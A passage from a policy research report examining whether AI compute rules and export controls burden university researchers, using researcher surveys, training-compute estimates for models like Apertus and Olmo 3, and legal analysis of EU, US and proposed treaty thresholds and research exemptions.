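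The sector counts are also now too coarse to detect further harm to universities. When academics produce one notable model out of 95, their share can hardly fall, and a rule that stopped half of all academic projects might not change it. Such a count would also miss many possible losses. A group that waits six months for chips may still publish its paper, and a student who cannot download a model may choose another topic. Researchers' own reports are more likely to reveal these losses.

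A better test would use Ahmed and Wahed's approach, comparing developers affected by a rule with similar unaffected developers before and after it begins. This is difficult for the EU's duties, which apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in Europe, because few large developers are left for comparison. The chip controls are more promising because they cut off buyers in only some countries.

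## Evidence from surveys and interviews with researchers

Since 2022, several groups have asked researchers how much compute they have and what holds their work back.

### Staff, data or chips

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States in June and July 2022 and published the results in *The Main Resource Is the Human* (2023). Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues describe the method more fully in *Resource Democratization* (2024). They compiled contact details for 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences while at a US institution, and for 3,894 people doing AI work in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, and two-thirds of the complete ones came from academics. They give no response rate, but if they wrote to everyone on their lists, fewer than 2% replied.

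Respondents rated how important different resources were to the project with which they had contributed most to their field in the past five years. Ninety percent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important, 52% said the same of "large amounts of compute", and 51% of "unique data". This wording favours talent, since almost every project needs skilled people and only some need large amounts of compute. A question about budgets gives a fairer comparison. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

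In the two years before the survey, respondents had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or staff more often than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, which was about as common a reason for revision as a shortage of staff. Researchers seem to scale a project down to fit their compute more readily than they give it up.

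In CSET's survey, academics reported spending less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but they reported using a similar number of GPU-hours, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. More academics than industry researchers said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, although academics were no more worried about the coming decade. Most academics did not see compute as a major reason they might leave for a company, which weakens Sastry and colleagues' argument that the compute shortage is driving professors into industry.

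### How the answers fit the record of large models

In the same year as the survey, companies working alone trained about 81% of large models. This is compatible with the survey results because most researchers never try to train one of the largest models, so a survey of researchers in general provides little information about the few who do. The divide does appear among academics who already used a lot of compute. Gelles and colleagues found that they were more worried about future access than any other group.

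Measuring compute in GPU-hours also ignores differences between chips. An hour on an A100, a data-centre chip, counts the same as an hour on an RTX 3090 gaming card, which has less than a quarter of its rated speed. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used cheaper, slower GPUs. Their highest answer category was "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", so a run of 10^25 FLOP, or about 7 million H100-hours, would have fallen in the same category as one a tenth of its size.

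Researchers also adapt their projects to the compute they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Someone who does this for years may truthfully report that compute rarely stops a project, even though limited compute has shaped their whole research programme. The survey measures how often people run into a limit, so it understates the limit's full effect.

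The answers are also old, since respondents gave them a few months before the release of ChatGPT. If training compute for the leading models has kept growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest runs of mid-2026 used roughly 600 times as much as those of mid-2022. In the survey, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven AI progress over the past decade, but only 40% expected it to do so over the next. The leading companies have since spent heavily on the expectation that it will. Language-model researchers, whose work has probably changed most, were too few in the sample for firm conclusions. Nobody outside the team can reanalyse their answers, because research-ethics restrictions kept the raw data out of CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the online archive that holds the questionnaire and analysis code.

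### What academics can use, and what they can train with it

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their hardware. They shared the survey for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and received 50 responses from 35 institutions in several countries. About 60% of the respondents were PhD students. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Researchers frustrated with their hardware may also have been more likely to respond.

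The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days, and 10% had access to H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only four gaming cards in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national pool of 10,000 H100s.

On a five-point scale of satisfaction with their access to GPUs, 66% of respondents chose three or lower. Three meant that they could run "many but not all" of the experiments they wanted, so some of this group had fairly modest complaints. Several respondents disliked the queues, with one reporting waits of up to two or three days and another saying that queues grew much longer before conference deadlines. Also, 41% said their university's cluster could not combine several machines for one job, which limits the size of model they can train.

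Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models, with the best settings they could find:

| Pythia model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
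| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

With optimized settings, a group with four A100s could train the 1-billion-parameter model in under three weeks, compared with 41 days on default settings. Khandelwal and colleagues present this as good news because many academics assume they cannot train such models at all. Only 17% of respondents reported training models from scratch on large datasets, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters. Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs for fine-tuning, running already trained models or training small ones.

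This encouraging result applies mainly to models of Pythia's generation, because developers now train small models on far more text. OLMo-1B, a later open model, was trained on ten times as many tokens as the Pythia model of the same size, so training it would take about half a year on four A100s. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took roughly 130 times as much compute as the largest Pythia model in the table. At the speed Khandelwal and colleagues estimated, training it on eight H100s would take more than eleven years.

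The survey by Hao and colleagues, published in October 2025, is more recent and larger. They recruited 229 first authors of 312 papers on foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, through university email lists and social media. They offered a $20 gift card and report no response rate. In each year, about half or more of the projects used one to four GPUs. The median accepted paper used four, the same number that Khandelwal's typical respondent could use.

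Agreement between the two surveys makes the figure of four GPUs more credible, but they measured different things. Hao and colleagues asked about the computing used for finished papers, so their data omit projects abandoned for lack of chips. They also found that published papers understate computing use. Of 140 papers that stated a number of GPUs, 65 had first authors who reported using more, and respondents suggested that some of the extra computing was used for experiments left out of the papers. When Hao and colleagues measured computing speed instead of counting GPUs, industry dominated the upper end of the range. This supports the suspicion that CSET's GPU-hours concealed a difference in hardware.

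Recent figures on the compute available to academics are scarce. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, published in November 2026, still relies on the 2024 survey. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026) draws on views from the country's universities, companies and government, and describes students trying to learn AI on personal laptops. One junior developer, who had never used GPUs in a real project, missed a deadline at work. Another participant said there was no money to buy enough GPUs.

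These surveys bear on public computing as well. CSET warned that handing out large amounts of compute might increase inequality, because the people who most want more are those who already use a lot. Experience with US national computing resources gives some support to this worry. Researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, made up about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and took roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

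### How open-model projects obtain compute

A group that wants to release a competitive language model needs more than four GPUs. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they work. The developers came from 14 open language-model projects, ranging from Meta's Llama to Masakhane, a volunteer network for African languages. The researchers started from widely downloaded models, then added community projects they knew of, and recruited people by email and through personal contacts. The sample therefore largely leaves out projects that failed for lack of compute.

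Public supercomputing centres provided computing power for several of the projects, and two of them made the first contact. An administrator of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, invited the company Hugging Face to stress-test it. That invitation grew into the BigScience Workshop, in which more than a thousand volunteers helped build the language model BLOOM. The project later helped secure more government money for GPUs. In Poland, the Cyfronet centre contacted the SpeakLeash Foundation while building a supercomputer called Helios. The engineers needed heavy jobs to test the machine, and training a Polish language model was more useful than running an artificial benchmark.

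A new supercomputer needs this kind of testing only once, so such invitations depend on luck and timing. Other projects had more formal arrangements. The German-led OpenGPT-X project used 800,000 publicly funded GPU-hours to train its model Teuken-7B, and more for experiments. In Canada, institutions pool machines and each professor or institute has a quota. A Masakhane interviewee described this system as providing "good enough compute, not excellent".

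Companies provided the rest. Google let a researcher at the National Library of Norway use its own AI chips for free, on condition that he publish the work openly. Masakhane had credits from Google and OpenAI, and AI Singapore worked with engineers from Google, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia. The chipmakers Intel and AMD helped the nonprofit EleutherAI partly because they wanted its training software to run well on their chips. A rule that made cloud companies more cautious about whom they serve could also affect these donations. A survey question about cloud budgets wouldn't capture that effect, because the researchers pay nothing.

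Individuals have pooled hardware on a smaller scale. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own machines. When one member fine-tuned a model but could not afford to make larger versions, others donated the compute to train it at 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

### Whether anyone blames the rules

The forum's members are the only group in these studies that complained at length about AI regulation. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and closely read 134 of the most discussed. Members objected that California's SB 1047 would require a "kill switch", and that nobody could build one into a model that anyone can download. Some suspected large companies of using safety as a pretext for rules that would protect their position.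 Others predicted that if regulators removed models from trusted websites, people would download them from riskier ones.

These are opinions about proposals, mostly from people who had no duties under them, and SB 1047 never became law. The sample also selects for enthusiasts who have put money and time into running models at home, and choosing the most-commented threads probably favours controversy. Lee and colleagues do not count how many members held each view. They recommend that regulators consider how people deploy a model as well as the scale of its training, but the posts contain no evidence that a training-compute threshold had left anyone without a model. When members discussed what puts people off open models, they cited awkward software, weaker performance and the cost of hardware.

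The US chip controls on China began about three months after CSET's main survey, so its respondents could not have reported any effects from them. Of the 85 respondents who commented on what the government should provide, 27 wrote about guidelines, standards or frameworks. Eight of those raised the need for ethical or legal frameworks for AI, and some of them wanted the government to enforce such standards.

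None of the 19 questions that Khandelwal and colleagues asked mentions regulation, although the chip controls had been in force for eighteen months by April 2024. In the last question, they invited any other details about access to compute. The answers they quote concern queues, poor connections between machines and too few chips. A respondent in Oman wrote that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging". Export controls, price or a small local market could explain this, but the respondent gives no reason in the quoted remark.

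Linåker and colleagues asked developers about obstacles to collaboration, so developers had an opening to bring up regulation. The main legal obstacle they reported was copyright in training data. An interviewee at Ant Group, a Chinese company, also described working around China's internet firewall and being unable to apply for Meta's Llama licence from mainland China. The licence restriction denied a developer access to an open-weight model, but the interviewee did not say whether it came from US law or Meta's own policy. Linåker and colleagues were struck by how little developers said about safety, given how much attention governments now pay to it.

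No published survey has measured the effect of compute rules on researchers. Respondents consistently name money, staff, data, queues and too few chips as constraints, but hardly any have been asked about regulation. Their silence about it is more informative about effects they would notice, such as a refused order or a licence form, because they would probably mention these when asked about problems with access. Other effects are harder for them to report. A department that pays more for its chips cannot tell how much of the increase comes from export controls, and nobody can report missing a model that a company decided not to release. A useful survey would ask about refusals, delivery times and prices before and after a rule takes effect, in the countries it covers and elsewhere.

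## Legal compute thresholds compared with real training runs

Where surveys don't cover training-compute thresholds, comparing the legal figures with the compute used to train real models can answer much of the question.

### The thresholds and the duties attached to them

The EU's AI Act has the lowest thresholds in force. The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market, including by offering it for download, must document how they built it, provide information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The figure comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding, and a model can be an exception whether its training compute is above or below it.

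The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large dataset. By the usual formula, a model of this size needs about 17 trillion training tokens to reach that figure. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, trained on 9 trillion tokens according to *ÜberWeb*, reached only 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. Both sets of duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since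 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Exemptions for research and open-source models remove some of these duties, mostly those at the lower level.

People who modify someone else's model take on duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. For a model that only just reached 10^23 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 7,000 times the compute needed to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Yet that much compute takes only about 23,000 H100-hours, which cost $65,000 to $120,000 at 2026 prices. A university group could spend that much teaching a small model a new language, and would then have to document its changes and the data it added, but not the whole model.

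American legislators have chosen a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and most of the duties they impose also depend on the developer's size. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a related measure, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three as targets of a clause in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. The clause would stop states from imposing new duties of this kind.

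| Law | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | Technical documentation, information for businesses using the model, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Also notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Report on each new model, incident reports |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, and revenue above $500 million a year | Also a published plan for managing catastrophic risks |
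| New York RAISE Act | 10^26, and revenue above $500 million a year | Published safety plan, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 | Report on each new model, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26, and over three years revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also a published safety plan, yearly outside audit, registration, regular risk reports |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26, and over three years revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with reports at least every six months |

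### Whether the federal bill could cover a university

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in the announcement of its introduction on 23 July that it focuses "only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This fits the bill's two higher tiers, but the lowest has no test of the developer's size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as any "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A university is an entity, and the definitions make no exception for universities. One that enrols students and sells services across state lines very probably operates in interstate commerce.

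A university in the lowest tier would have fairly light duties. When it released a model, it would have to publish a report covering details such as the model's intended uses, the languages it handles and any risk assessments. It would have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives were in immediate danger. The penalties would be heavier, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of who developed it.

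The spending requirements in the two higher tiers would exclude universities. Many research universities take in more than $50 million over three years, and the largest take in more than $5 billion, but none is known to spend $1 billion on AI development in that time.

Fine-tuning could also bring a developer into the lowest tier, because the bill counts the compute of the original training run plus any later fine-tuning. Suppose a company released the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a university fine-tuned it on a single machine. The resulting model would count as a frontier model. Whether the university would count as its developer depends on how a court read the words "has trained". The better reading is probably that it wouldn't, since the university would have used only a tiny fraction of the compute. One added sentence could remove the doubt, but the definitions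 currently set no minimum for fine-tuning, unlike the EU's one-third rule or the 3 × 10^25 operations in SB 1047.

### Nine models and three thresholds

Apertus, the open Swiss model, is the most useful academic test case. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), written by staff of the Swiss supercomputing centre and its partners, calls it a first for academia at its size. For its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives:

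6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers' own estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% higher than the formula's result. The formula undercounts compute for long texts, which probably explains much of the difference. By either estimate, Apertus used more than sixty times the EU's lower threshold, about two-thirds of the upper one, and less than 7% of the American threshold.

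Olmo 3 is the latest flagship language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. Ai2 announced no successor between August and November 2026. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, and its training dataset contains six trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. These figures imply about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is plausible given the chip time. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 1,024 H100s running for about 56 days, or 1.4 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that would yield 2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the 56 days also included testing, later stages of training and at least a day lost to faults.

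For comparison, the table includes a typical research experiment from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), whose main models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. The estimates for DeepSeek's two models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Every model listed except Grok 4 has open weights or comes from a research experiment.

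| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-billion-parameter experiment | Research team | 1.5 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Alibaba | 8.6 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
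| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 6.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The prediction that no university trains a model above the legal thresholds is therefore wrong for the EU's lower threshold but, based on public figures, right for 10^26. At 10^25, the one possible exception is a 375-billion-parameter model from the university MBZUAI. Its training would have passed 10^25 with 4.4 trillion tokens if the model uses all its parameters for every token, or with 44 trillion if it uses only a tenth of them.

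Among the open-weight models in the table, only Llama 3.1 405B is large enough for the EU's upper threshold, where systemic-risk duties begin, to give its developer a reason to withhold the weights. The Chinese models and gpt-oss-120B used between a tenth and a half of the threshold amount of compute. Their developers could publish models of this size without meeting those duties, unless the Commission designated one as posing systemic risk. But these models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well be larger.

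### What universities can afford, now and later

A well-funded university group can pay for a run of 10^23 FLOP, and some research projects already use nearly that much compute. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to combine different sources of training data, took about 51,000 GPU-hours on chips similar to the H100, including failed jobs, compared with about 70,000 for a run of 10^23 FLOP. But *LinMix* divided that time among more than 7,000 tiny models and a few dozen larger ones, and the largest took only about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Because thresholds count each model's compute separately, research that compares many small models falls below them.

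Apertus's developers estimate that they could repeat its training in about 90 days on 4,096 chips if the system ran well. At that pace, those chips would take 3.7 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Ai2 has one of the largest budgets of any public-interest developer. Its *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. If Ai2 spent the whole sum on renting H100s for one run, it could buy between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. But no developer can put its whole budget into one run. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If it took up that share here, the final model would get roughly 10^25 FLOP.

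Newer chips somewhat shorten the time needed to reach the thresholds. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, tested Ai2's training software on up to 512 of Nvidia's B300 chips. In their largest full-scale configuration, each chip performed 858 trillion useful operations per second. Running all 512 chips at that speed for a year would give about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, Ai2 could cross the upper EU threshold after about nine months of uninterrupted training and the American one after about seven years.

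Budgets and chips won't stand still, so a threshold that is out of reach today may not stay there. If a fixed budget keeps buying about 1.4 times as much compute each year, as the long-run price trend suggests, these dates follow:

- A group with $100,000 to spend on one run, which buys 3 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP now, reaches 10^23 in two to four years. It needs more than twenty years to reach 10^26.
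- A project with the budget of Apertus passes 10^25 a little over a year after the original run, and 10^26 after about eight years.
- If that project's budget also doubles every year, it passes 10^26 in under three years.

The first two estimates may be too early, because H100 rental prices rose in 2026 instead of falling. The third assumes a rate of growth that few public funders could sustain. Still, a large public project will probably cross 10^25 FLOP soon. Apertus would have crossed it if it had been trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and Alibaba already trains its small Qwen3 models on 36 trillion.

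These dates also assume that the thresholds do not change. The Commission must adjust the EU's upper threshold when technology makes this necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Commerce Department official would review the American figures at least every two years, taking account of cheaper hardware and better algorithms, and could raise but not lower them. A later regulator therefore could not lower the compute threshold far enough to cover ordinary academic work, though Congress could still do so by passing another law.

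### Compute as a proxy for risk

Raising a threshold protects small developers, but it may also exempt models that have become dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026, which costs roughly $1 million in H100 time. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold into the range that universities can afford.

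*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) is the fullest official discussion of this problem. Governor Newsom had asked three scholars to advise him after he vetoed SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. The resulting report identifies real advantages of training compute: accepted methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they start, and data-centre operators may be able to check it. The report's main objection is that compute predicts risk poorly, because it does not reflect how a developer releases a model or how many people use it. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, also need very different amounts of compute.

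Some newer techniques make training compute an even less reliable measure. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a trained model use more compute on each question, which doesn't add to its training compute. They also train small models on the output of large ones (distillation), and it is unclear how much of the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should not be used alone to set legal thresholds. If legislators use it at all, it may work best as a simple first filter that picks out developers for closer examination. That examination could cover a model's performance in tests of dangerous abilities, or the number of people who depend on it. More than sixty people and organisations commented on a draft. They disagreed about whether compute thresholds were worth keeping, but everyone who discussed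 the thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws.

The EU's upper threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can also look beyond compute. The American laws combine compute with a test of the developer's finances. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size, pointing out that DeepSeek, a small company, built a highly influential model. The FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending avoids part of this problem by ignoring a firm's other business, but it still measures the developer rather than the danger of the model.

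A second test based on the number of users would exclude nearly all academic models. A test based on dangerous abilities could cover a small model of viruses or toxins that a biology department had trained for a few thousand dollars, if legislators applied it without a compute threshold. The threshold is a crude filter, but it lets academics know before they start training whether the rules could apply to their model.

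### A threshold low enough to stop misuse

The opposite response to the weakness of compute as a proxy is to regulate much smaller amounts of it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what this would involve. Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. He concedes that developers may have tuned their models to such tests.

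Puri then estimated how much compute four harmful campaigns would take using models with under 30 billion parameters. He based the scale of the campaigns on real cases. One imitated the automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The others were an email fraud against a company with 1,000 employees, a telephone scam using a cloned voice, and the production of 100,000 fake nude images. He measured the compute used to generate text, sound and images on an older Nvidia chip, the V100, and varied assumptions such as model size and message length. Ten V100s, which he says cost only thousands of dollars second-hand, could supply enough compute for even his highest estimates.

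Puri estimated the compute behind five legitimate uses, including predicting 559 protein structures with AlphaFold, a biology model from Google DeepMind. He reports that each took more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, and concludes that a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt much academic and business work.

His figures don't support such a broad claim. At two operations per parameter for each token, his assumptions imply 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 FLOP for the Brexit campaign. He estimates that transcribing a day of call-centre calls takes no more than 10^14 FLOP and screening a company's email no more than 10^15, both well below the campaign's range. His conclusion holds for the scientific example. Predicting the protein structures took 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP, about as much as the largest version of the Brexit campaign or more, so no limit could reliably stop the campaign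 and allow the protein predictions.

These amounts are also tiny. One H100 can perform 10^18 operations in under an hour, and the lowest threshold in force is 100,000 times higher. The comparison isn't exact, because the laws count the compute used to train a model, while Puri mostly measured the compute used to run one. Anyone can run a downloaded model without training anything, so even a very low training threshold would not have prevented these campaigns. To prevent them, a government would have to control access to ordinary chips, which would affect nearly every researcher who uses AI. Puri favours other measures, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, detecting fake media and preparing the public. He acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully.

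### A proposed limit of sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter regime for a different reason. They believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, so they have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to make it safe. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

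The draft treaty prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft also prohibits using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train models that already exist when the treaty begins. Training Apertus and Olmo 3 32B would have been illegal, though Olmo would have exceeded the limit only slightly. The 1.6-billion-parameter experiment and nearly all academic fine-tuning would have been unrestricted.

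To enforce these limits, governments would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold so that smaller groups could do little harm. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At the 40% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic used for the other estimates here, they would need 18 days and five years, respectively. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many.

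Universities do. The limit applies to combined speed or combined memory, whichever a group of chips exceeds first, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory:

| Chips | Compared with the limit | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPUs, typical of academics surveyed in 2024 | At most a quarter of the speed, if they are H100s | No |
| One server with eight H100s | Half | No |
| One server with eight B300s | About 1.8 times the memory | Yes |
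| 16 GH200s, used for the 1-billion-parameter models in *LinMix* | Same speed, 1.2 times the memory | Yes |
| 32 H100s, used for the 1.6-billion-parameter experiment | Twice | Yes |
| Princeton's 300 H100s | 19 times | Yes |
| 1,024 H100s, used for Olmo 3 | 64 times | Yes |
| 4,096 GH200s, used for Apertus | At least 256 times | Yes |

The memory rule makes the limit stricter than it sounds. Seventeen A100s with 80 gigabytes each would exceed it, although together they are only about as fast as five or six H100s. The draft also counts all the AI chips in one place, whoever uses them, so a researcher who uses only four GPUs would be using a covered cluster if they were in a university machine room with dozens of others. Most central university clusters built for AI would probably be covered, while a single older server in a laboratory would not. Scher and colleagues add that governments might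 later need to lower the limit to eight H100s.

A covered university could keep its chips but would have to register them, admit inspectors and give 14 days' notice before moving any. It might have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely, which Scher and colleagues consider a modest burden because cloud customers already work that way. A group that wanted to avoid monitoring could often do the same work more slowly on fewer chips. The 1.6-billion-parameter experiment took two days on 32 H100s, so it would take about four days on 16.

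The draft's restrictions on research would affect academics more than its limit on chips would. Scher and colleagues argue that better algorithms would soon make any compute limit useless, so they would also prohibit research that brings more capable general AI closer. Their list of methods used to build leading models includes selecting training data, designing neural networks and dividing training among many chips. *LinMix*, the metadata experiment and the work of Tao and colleagues all fall within those categories. The draft would let officials make exceptions for safety testing, medical technology and other work they judged safe, but a university studying how to train language models more efficiently would have to persuade them that its project qualified.

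## Research and open-source exemptions in the law

Universities already train models above the EU's lower compute threshold, so in Europe they rely on exemptions from the rules. Legislators can define an exemption in four main ways: by activity, institution, form of release or size of developer.

An exemption for an activity, usually scientific research, applies wherever the work takes place, so it protects hospitals, nonprofits and lone researchers as well as universities. But officials have to decide what counts as research, and the companies that train the largest models do a great deal of it. Researchers can also lose their protection if they do something a court regards as separate from research, such as publishing a model.

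Exempting institutions is simpler, because officials can look up whether a university is accredited. But such an exemption leaves out people who do the same work elsewhere, such as researchers at the nonprofits Ai2 and EleutherAI or volunteers at Masakhane.

An exemption for open release protects anyone who publishes a model under a free licence, including a large company. It leaves out researchers who have to restrict their models, for example because a hospital supplied the training data on the condition that they do so.

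A size exemption exempts developers below a set level of compute, revenue or spending, whatever they do. It can fail to cover a big public project, and a test based on revenue may treat a rich university like a rich company. The EU's lower threshold partly works as a size exemption for academics. The draft guidelines set it at 10^22 FLOP (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025), and the European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised it to 10^23. Several of the small models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and nonprofits that had trained them only for research, and the Commission decided that such models were not typical of what the Act should cover.

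### The EU's exclusion for scientific research

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes models and systems built specifically, and "put into service", for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It doesn't mention universities, so companies can use it too. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, interprets this wording to mean that the developer must have built the model for science and that nobody may use it for anything else. His examples of qualifying models include one that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. A general chatbot doesn't qualify just because biologists use it. According to the Act's preamble, other AI systems remain covered when people use them for research.

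The biggest uncertainty is whether the exclusion covers publishing a model. Article 2(6) refers to "putting into service", which means supplying a system for its first use, either to its user or within the developer's own organisation. It doesn't mention "placing on the market", which is usually the relevant legal step when a model is released to the public. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, therefore argue that the exclusion covers in-house research and direct use by a collaborator, but perhaps not a model that researchers upload to GitHub or Hugging Face, as leading conferences encourage them to do.

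Wernick and Meding also suggest that uploading a model falls outside the dictionary definition of research, since researchers could investigate their question without uploading it. This argument is weak because other scientists often need the model to check a result, and checking results is part of science. Wernick and Meding's argument from the wording of Article 2(6) is stronger.

However, a model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supplying it for free. Under EU guidance on product law, whether an activity is commercial depends in each case on how regularly someone supplies a product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Wernick and Meding answer that the concept is very broad and that the Act allows public authorities and individuals to be providers, its term for the developers who bear most of the duties.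 That shows that a public body can act commercially, but not that all its uploads are commercial. A doctoral student who posts a single model alongside a paper has a good case for exclusion, and a much stronger one than a university that maintains a family of models for businesses to build on.

The Commission's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. They make no exception for universities, though they call for case-by-case assessment. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer. Wernick and Meding would rather have legislators settle the question than wait for a researcher to be taken to court.

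### Work before release

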